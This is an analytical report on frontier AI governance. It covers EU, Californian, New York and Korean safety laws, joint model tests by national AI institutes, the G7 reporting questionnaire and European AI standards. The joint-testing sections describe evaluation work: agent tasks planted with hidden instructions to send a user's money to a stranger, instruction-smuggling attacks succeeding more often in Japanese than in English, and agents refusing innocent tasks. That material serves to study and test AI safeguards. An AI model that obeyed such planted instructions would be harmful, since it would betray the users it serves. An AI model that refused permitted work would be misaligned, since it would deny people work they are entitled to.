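The EU asks developers for safety frameworks through its code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts and stakeholders finished in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers who sign the code agree to write a framework before they put such a model on the market. The framework must address weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also makes comparison easier than the Seoul commitments do, because signatories must define risk tiers that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

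Signing the code is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that in 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity, on the reasoning that they "have limited legal effect". The code's detailed rules therefore bind only the companies that signed.

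California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has more legal force but is less prescriptive. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the law treats death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or damage above $1 billion, as catastrophic. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that large developers must review the framework every year and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The duty to report on internal use is unusual because most AI rules apply only once a product reaches customers.

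New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as SB 53, according to Zhang and colleagues, but with some stricter provisions. South Korea's AI Basic Act takes a different form, requiring AI businesses to assess and manage risks. Its enforcement decree of January 2026 sets three conditions for the most advanced models, which must exceed 10²⁶ operations, be state of the art and meet a test of severity.

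| Law | In effect | Models and developers covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms | Administrative fines |
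| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only where yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that also meet two further tests | None in the Act or its decree | None, as there is no duty to report |

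A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be treated as having systemic risk in the EU unless its developer proved otherwise, but would fall outside the frontier rules in California and Korea. Above 10²⁶ operations the laws overlap, but a company that operates in Europe, California and New York could still face three different deadlines for reporting the same accident. The accident might also fall into different legal categories, because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU rules.

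The Korean gap may narrow, because a draft notice for operators of the most powerful models was out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues finished their paper in August 2026. Until something like it takes effect, the closest thing Korea has to an incident rule for advanced AI is a set of voluntary guidelines in which its financial supervisor asks financial companies to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system.

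Zhang and colleagues see "emerging global convergence" around frontier safety policies, which fairly describes the document developers have to produce. A company could probably write one framework and adapt it for the EU, California and New York, which is a useful kind of interoperability. But the laws mostly let each company define what level of capability is dangerous, so two developers can comply while working to different standards. California and New York come closest to having identical rules because one state borrowed the other's text.

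SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework, and a precise commitment is much easier to violate than a phrase like "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's demand for measurable tiers partly addresses the vagueness, but no one has yet published evidence that either law has made the frameworks more precise.

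### Who checks that companies comply

Nobody in particular checks whether companies keep the Seoul commitments. Homewood and colleagues observe that people outside a company, and many inside it, often cannot tell whether it follows its safety framework. They propose that companies hire independent reviewers to check this. Such compliance reviews would not assess whether the framework itself is good enough, so a company with a very weak one could pass. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Giving outsiders access to company files also carries risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

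The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and restrict or withdraw a model, while California's attorney general can sue. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53 left out the section on third-party audits that was in State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that such provisions could return under the next governor.

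In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules on their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that in November the state recommended further legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

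The federal government opposes state regulation of AI, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage it. Zhang and colleagues think the state laws are generally safe from the order, because overriding them takes an act of Congress.

### Whether the laws came from Seoul

The dates suggest that the framework idea did not originate in Seoul. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, with help from METR, two months before the Bletchley summit. METR published a broader proposal later that month. The idea was that if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place. This simple logic suited lawmakers as well as companies, because people who disagree about whether models will soon be able to do X can still agree on what should happen if they can.

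State politics can explain the California and New York laws without reference to the Seoul summit. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit. Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group to study the subject, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes. La Nación, citing Anthropic, traces SB 53's emphasis on disclosure to that group's advice to "trust but verify". New York then followed California.

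In the passages METR quotes, the threshold clauses of SB 53 and the EU code mention neither Seoul nor any company. Zhang and colleagues write that companies' frameworks "informed" the rules in the EU, California and New York. This is plausible because the laws require a type of document that companies had already invented, but the evidence would look much the same without the Seoul commitments.

South Korea's AI law suggests that the Seoul texts did not strongly influence legislators. One would expect their influence to be clearest there, because South Korea co-hosted the summit and passed its law within a year. Ministers at the summit named biological weapons and loss of control as the risks to plan for, but Schwab and colleagues found that the Act names no catastrophic risk of this kind. Its risk provisions concern matters such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights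 and financial stability.

The idea of company safety commitments also spread to China, although its government had stayed out of the Seoul texts. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. These measures remain voluntary, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework.

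The Seoul commitments probably increased the number of companies with frameworks. That number rose from three in METR's first comparison to twelve around the date the companies had agreed to. Legislators find it easier to require something that a whole industry already claims to do, so the commitments may have made the laws easier to pass without supplying their content.

### Rules in countries without a frontier developer

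Most governments have no frontier laboratory to inspect. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen countries in this position, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in force or published by 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

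Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, which looks like the beginning of a common standard, but only 20 of the 101 instruments and 85 of the 382 provisions were legally binding. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

Schwab and colleagues counted 94 requirements in mandatory language, such as "must", but most were outside binding law. Some are in unpassed bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Others are in official guidance, such as Japan's rules for government purchases of generative AI. These rules are not legally enforceable, but a supplier that ignores them loses the contract. One expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A count of all mandatory requirements would therefore include many that do not work, and counting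 only binding laws would leave out some effective rules.

The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. According to the paper's detailed findings, only two of those six require a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the EU Act and one in Korea's, although the abstract lists only the EU requirement. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation can evaluate itself, and most name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure.

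Rules on incident reporting are even sparser. Ten jurisdictions impose no reporting duty of their own, and only three provisions in the collection state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are the EU's, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

The study leans towards the EU, because its categories come partly from the AI Act and it then found that the EU covered them best. It uses a deliberately chosen set of countries that excludes the United States and China, so its proportions do not describe the world. Its provision counts measure how much text there is on a subject, which is a poor guide to how strict the rules are. Even so, the contrast between 94 requirements and so few binding duties on developers is too large for these choices to explain.

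Only five of the 101 instruments came from financial supervisors, and none was a statute, but four of the five contained 15 of the 55 recommendations that an authority had power to enforce. Schwab and colleagues attribute this high share to an existing relationship, since the firms are already on the supervisor's register and expect questions at the next visit. The supervisors' reach is narrow, however, because a banking supervisor can ask a bank how it uses a model but cannot ask the developer how it trained one.

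The frontier laws have the opposite limitation. They cover developers based on computing power, whatever industry later uses the model, and largely let each company set its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. A bank that builds a lending tool on such a model can read the developer's framework, but most frameworks concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In METR's comparison, only Cohere and NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination as a risk, and neither framework contained a capability threshold.

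## Joint model tests and the G7 reporting format

Outsiders need a common measure to compare models from companies with different thresholds, and governments have tried to create one in two ways. Since 2024, the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the EU have been testing models together. The G7 has also asked the OECD to collect developers' answers to a shared set of questions.

### The network and its new name

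The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul leaders' statement on safety science and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. In the network's *Mission statement*, the heads of the institutes agreed to "help drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". The institutes do not license models through the network, and they warned readers not to treat their early results as a judgment on whether any system was fit for release.

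In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

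The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and at home it helps industry write voluntary standards. The narrower, more technical mandate may explain why the United States remains in the network despite refusing the Paris statement, but it also makes the network an unlikely source of binding rules.

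The members have published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a benchmark in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan; Britain for hacking |
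| July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, Australia and the EU for hacking |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same set of school mathematics problems, showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the teams then shared their code and logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output and used different methods to extract its final answer. Either difference can lower the score, for instance when the output is cut off before the model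 reaches its answer. Once the teams had aligned their methods, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

The reading test produced a wider gap, which debugging could not close because no team had made a mistake. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the test also measured whether the model made up answers. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team refined the instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the American team's test.

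Testers should try to get the best performance out of a model, as the Americans did, if they want to know the most it could do, but probably not if they want to know how it will serve an ordinary customer.

### Judging answers in ten languages

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts meant to get the models to invade someone's privacy, help with crimes, infringe copyright or disobey their instructions. Singapore ran them all. A third model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and annotators at the institutes did the same by hand. Australia and Japan reran the Chinese and Japanese prompts in slightly different computing environments to see whether the environment affected the results.

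*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English. The automated judge's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu answers.

The Japanese institute's figures show that the judge was too lenient. On one set of 400 prompts, annotators found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the second model, it flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. A company that relied on this judge alone would have reported about half as many unacceptable answers as the annotators found for the first model, and just over a third as many for the second.

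Human judges also disagreed. When a prompt asked how someone might disable copyright protection, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on. The Canadian team found a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's work, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The prompt was meant to test whether the model would help with an infringement, but the request was harmless under Canadian law. The correct grade depends on the country, so better translation would not have solved this problem.

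Britain ran the hacking tests with one agreed set of prompts and one software tool. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review. But if one institute runs nearly everything, there are fewer independent results to compare, and a mistake like the one in Singapore's mathematics score is harder to spot.

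### When a low score does not mean harm

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI programs that plan their own steps and use tools such as email. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller.

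Those figures include failures that did no harm, since an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. The agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. France's institute concluded that testers should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task, since success means something different in each.

Poor ability can make a model look safe, too. The smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian annotators suspected it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in the language as their Farsi improves.

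For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran a common baseline and then varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else they changed. In one set of runs, the same model solved 67.5% of the tasks in one benchmark and 10.5% in another. A law that required developers to test for hacking ability without naming a benchmark would let them choose which of these scores to report.

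Seah and colleagues openly report the faults they found, including a puzzle that told the agent to open a file under the wrong name. That error alone caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. Their report also mixes up two models. The detailed analysis shows one model getting worse as testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random its output is, but the list of key findings attributes the decline to the other model. Since even specialists from several governments can make this mistake, a regulator should probably ask for the logs as well as the summary.

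### Who gets to run the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to identify what each institute did. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from marking Swahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

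Adan and colleagues argue that a country can take part in a test without being able to conduct one. They acknowledge that documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada's position also suggests that money is only part of the explanation. Still, the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India is not a member, and Kenya, which has the most expertise in Swahili, had little control over the scoring. A common test designed this way could be least accurate in the countries that have the least influence over it.

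The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one by the network. Smaller groups have continued joint testing. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint evaluation of agents that expose private data during routine use, with no attacker involved. The third exercise had shown that agents have difficulty avoiding such leaks.

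### Guidance, but no rule yet

The network has since written down what its members learned, publishing eight points of agreement in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets them out. Members agreed that evaluators should state what they are testing for, give enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. Members and industry representatives could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A fixed template would make reports much easier to compare.

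The first full guidance document followed in July 2026. It covers tests that software scores without direct human judgement (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote it for third-party evaluators and built on an existing NIST document (NAAIMES, 2026). Its advice on comparability covers the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The three institutes had differed on both in 2024, so the joint tests seem to have informed the guidance.

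The guidance is advisory, and UK AISI's announcement names no regulation that adopts it. Its most plausible route into law is through the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office took part directly in the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If its staff use the network's methods when they investigate a developer, those methods could gain legal weight before any legislator has voted on them.

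### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework based on those actions, after a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries.

Organisations answer structured questions about their own practices. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the topics include how they assess and manage risk, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification.

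*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies in the first batch, in April 2025. The OECD drew on 20 submissions for its analysis later that year and counts 25 reports for the first round as a whole. Those reporting included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Japanese firms Fujitsu and NTT, and some advisory, research and educational organisations. Twenty-five is a modest number for a scheme backed by seven large economies, though several of the most important developers took part.

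The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* presents its findings as preliminary. The main finding is that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, according to the press release, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. These methods include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and tools that use AI.

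That finding rests on the organisations' own reports. A common questionnaire can show which practices companies publicly claim and which questions they leave blank. If companies update their answers, it can also show whether their accounts change from year to year. Customers or journalists with contrary evidence can compare it with the published answers.

The answers cannot show how well a practice works, or whether two companies mean the same thing by it. If two developers both report adversarial testing, one may have hired specialists for three months, while the other may have had its own engineers spend an afternoon on it. The institutes had a milder version of this problem when they tested the same model on the same questions, and they solved it by sharing their logs with one another. The OECD has no comparable way to check what a company did. Reporting is also voluntary, so the companies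 that report may well have better practices than those that don't.

In 2026 the OECD relaunched the framework to attract a wider range of organisations. IT-Online reports that the streamlined version should suit small and medium-sized firms, and that it aligns with several risk management systems as well as the Hiroshima code. That alignment could save companies work if a regulator accepted the report in place of some of its own paperwork. But a wider range of organisations also makes the reports harder to compare, since a small firm that has bought a chatbot and the company that trained it will have quite different things to say about risk.

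### What companies promised at New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made two voluntary commitments about measurement. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to give governments better evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, and to strengthen testing across languages and cultural settings. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* adds the Indian participants BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

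*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment the first of its kind and credits it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment addresses a weakness that appeared in the Japanese institute's tests for the second joint exercise, where attempts to smuggle instructions past one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A developer that tested only in English would have understated the success rate in Japanese by more than half.

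However, the commitments leave companies free to choose their tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. One company could hire native speakers to write prompts, while another could run its English tests through a translation program and have a model grade the answers. Both would have kept the commitment, but their results would not be comparable. The usage data would also be hard to compare if each company sorted conversations into its own categories of work.

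Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, may provide a public record of what companies have done since. In July 2026 it announced an online hub to track actions arising from international summits, and it plans to open the hub to the public in spring 2027. Organisations will document their own progress there, but a separate annual report is supposed to assess the evidence independently.

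### Whether measurement has to come first

Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, argues that the field "does not lack principles" but needs a verified, shared baseline of good practice. The joint tests strongly support this view. A numerical threshold is only as reliable as the method used to measure against it, and in 2024 three competent institutes could not agree on how well a model answered questions about a short passage. Even if their governments had first agreed on a common pass mark, the same law would have led to different outcomes.

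Voluntary measurement may never become comparable, because companies can choose what to report and how, as the Hiroshima reports and the New Delhi commitments show. Developing shared guidance also takes time. The network published its first guidance document, which covers automated tests of language models, twenty months after its first joint test. By then many developers were selling agents, which the members plan to give particular attention in their next round of work.

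I think both sides are partly right, because they have different rules in mind. Shared measurement has to come before pass marks, but not before a duty to record a test's settings, keep the logs and let a qualified outsider rerun the test. That duty would supply much of the evidence needed to develop a shared measure. Some details would still have to stay secret. Canada's institute, whose case for openness UK AISI summarises, would withhold those that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. That exception is reasonable for biological weapons, but much harder to justify for a test of whether a chatbot gives worse answers in Swahili.

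### What a sector regulator could use

Both schemes deal with advanced AI in general, and neither imposes a legal duty on anyone. The joint tests produce scores without a pass mark, and the questionnaire produces descriptions. The institutes can check one another's work, at least when more than one of them runs the same test, while the OECD does not certify what companies tell it. The political origins of both schemes are well documented. The network goes back to Seoul, and the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* records that G7 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to a reporting framework in their communiqué from Apulia, Italy. Neither scheme has led to a rule that requires its method.

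Some of the test material would already interest a banking supervisor. One prompt in the second exercise had the model act as a bank's chatbot, gave it two customers' records and told it in Japanese to discuss only the logged-in customer's account. The user then switched to Hindi and asked for another customer's balance, and the model refused in Hindi. But a real bank would use login checks, filters and staff alongside the model, and the supervisor needs to know whether the whole system keeps the balance private. The network's members agree that evaluators should test complete systems as well as models, but they have not yet settled how.

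## European technical standards for the AI Act

The joint tests and the Hiroshima questionnaire gave regulators voluntary ways to examine AI, whereas the EU started with a law. Its AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. If broad principles about AI can become requirements that an inspector can check, this should happen in the EU.

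### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards on particular parts of a law. In May 2023 it sent a request on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and it updated the request in June 2025. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021. National bodies such as Germany's DIN send experts to its working groups.

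Once a working group has a complete draft, the national standards bodies collect public comments and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. The group revises the text, the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. Every national body must then adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. These bodies include those of Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the same text becomes a national standard in countries where the AI Act is not law.

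A published standard gains legal effect in the EU only after the Commission has checked that it properly covers the legal requirements and cited it in the Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, according to the Commission's request for the standards. An authority can still argue that the system breaks the law, but the burden of proof is on the authority. Companies may also prove compliance without using the standard. In *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian column in Digi.no on the Act's delay, a member of JTC 21 told companies to expect the standards to make compliance clearer but not easier.

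By late October 2026, only one AI standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI, including how they document and control their work. The standard entered enquiry in late 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

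CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up standards development. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allowed them to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

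### Risk management, from principle to draft standard

Almost every international text on AI calls for risk management. The OECD's 2019 principles say that those who build and operate AI should manage its risks systematically and continuously, in each phase of a system's life. The Council of Europe convention calls for states to adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. A company could agree with both and still not know what to document or how much risk is acceptable.

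Article 9 of the AI Act is more demanding. It applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and predictable misuse. It must reduce those risks, starting with the design, and test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", which the article does not define, and revisit that judgement as evidence comes in after the sale.

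The draft European standard prEN 18228 breaks the duty to manage risk into steps. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Managers set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and competent staff write a plan. They identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, test the system, add controls in an order of preference and assess the remaining risk. The records go into a risk management file.

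In a tool that ranks job applications, the hazard might be training data from a company that mostly hired men. The danger arises when a recruiter interviews only the top twenty names, and the harm is that a qualified woman never gets an interview. The provider could set a limit on how far shortlisting rates may differ between equally qualified men and women, test the tool, retrain it on better data and test it again. An inspector could then ask to see the limit, both sets of results and the reasons for accepting the remaining gap, an inspection that the OECD principle alone would not make possible.

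However, the standard would not include the limit itself. Providers must set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider might tolerate a difference of two percentage points and another ten, and both could follow every step. The second would need evidence for its choice, and an authority might reject that choice. The standard would make the two companies' files comparable, but it would not ensure that their products were equally fair.

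A committee writing for every sector could hardly have set a single threshold, because a tolerable error rate for software that sorts job applications has no bearing on a safety sensor in a lift. The draft leaves room for other standards and regulations to require specific methods, so any common thresholds would probably have to come from rules for particular fields.

The draft takes its approach from product safety and its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices. This approach works best for physical injuries, which engineers can count per million uses. Unfair rejections have no agreed unit of measurement, and the degree of protection for a right can vary between countries. An annex on fundamental rights covers this variation and how to set criteria for acceptable interference. The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance but adds no requirements.

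### Why an ISO certificate does not cover the product

Many companies will already have worked with two international standards that ISO and the IEC, the main global standards bodies, published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risk and is not designed for certification. It builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

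An organisation's objectives can include profit and reputation as well as safety, so a supplier could reasonably record the chance of losing a big customer as an AI risk under ISO/IEC 23894. The European draft covers harm to people and, according to its scope, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society, although it mostly leaves them to decide what to do about the results.

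Suppose a certified company sells two recruitment tools. It tested one thoroughly, but its tests of the other missed a serious bias. The certificate may cover the work on both, because the auditor examined how the company manages AI, usually by sampling its records. The AI Act, however, requires each tool to meet the requirements.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also creates no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard for the Act. Even the new European quality management standard, EN 18286, would not be enough on its own. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of the first in a set of standards, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show that it meets the risk management requirements in Article 9.

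The certificate can still save work. A company that already assigns responsibility for each model, keeps test records and investigates complaints will have much of the material for its European file. Interoperability is limited, however, because the company can reuse some of its evidence but the certificate does not establish that it complies with the AI Act.

### A timetable that slipped twice

| Step | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
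|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025, later extended to August 2025 | Both deadlines missed; one standard cited by late October 2026 |
| Risk management draft goes to enquiry | 12 February 2025 | Went out on 7 May 2026 |
| Risk management standard appears | In time for the April 2025 deadline | Planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
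| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Based on the dates in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft risk management standard reached its enquiry almost 15 months late, although DIN's *AI Risk Management* shows that the project began in April 2024.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reported in 2024 that committee members struggled to agree on which new standards the Act needed and what each should cover. The Commission had also set a tight original deadline of less than two years, and the Act's text was not final until halfway through that period. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

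In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of its Digital Omnibus. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said, "This is not about backing down from the rules," as quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In the final regulation of July 2026, the European Union blamed the postponement on delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

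The Commission wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. At the same pace, a risk management standard published in March 2027 would gain legal effect around July, five months before companies need it. That leaves little room for delay, especially since the draft relies on another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, but those were late too.

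The delay could also exempt some systems from the Act's high-risk rules permanently. Systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. The July 2026 regulation confirms that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling the same model unchanged. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Companies update AI products often, so many of these systems should eventually come under the rules, but providers would have a reason to delay improvements that count as significant design changes.

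### Who writes the standards

Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and employers usually pay for the experts' time. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Its researcher Bram Vranken objected to handing public policy on fairness and fundamental rights to a private body. Manufacturers have long helped write safety standards for their own products, such as plugs and boilers, but those standards did not have to address how much discrimination a product may cause.

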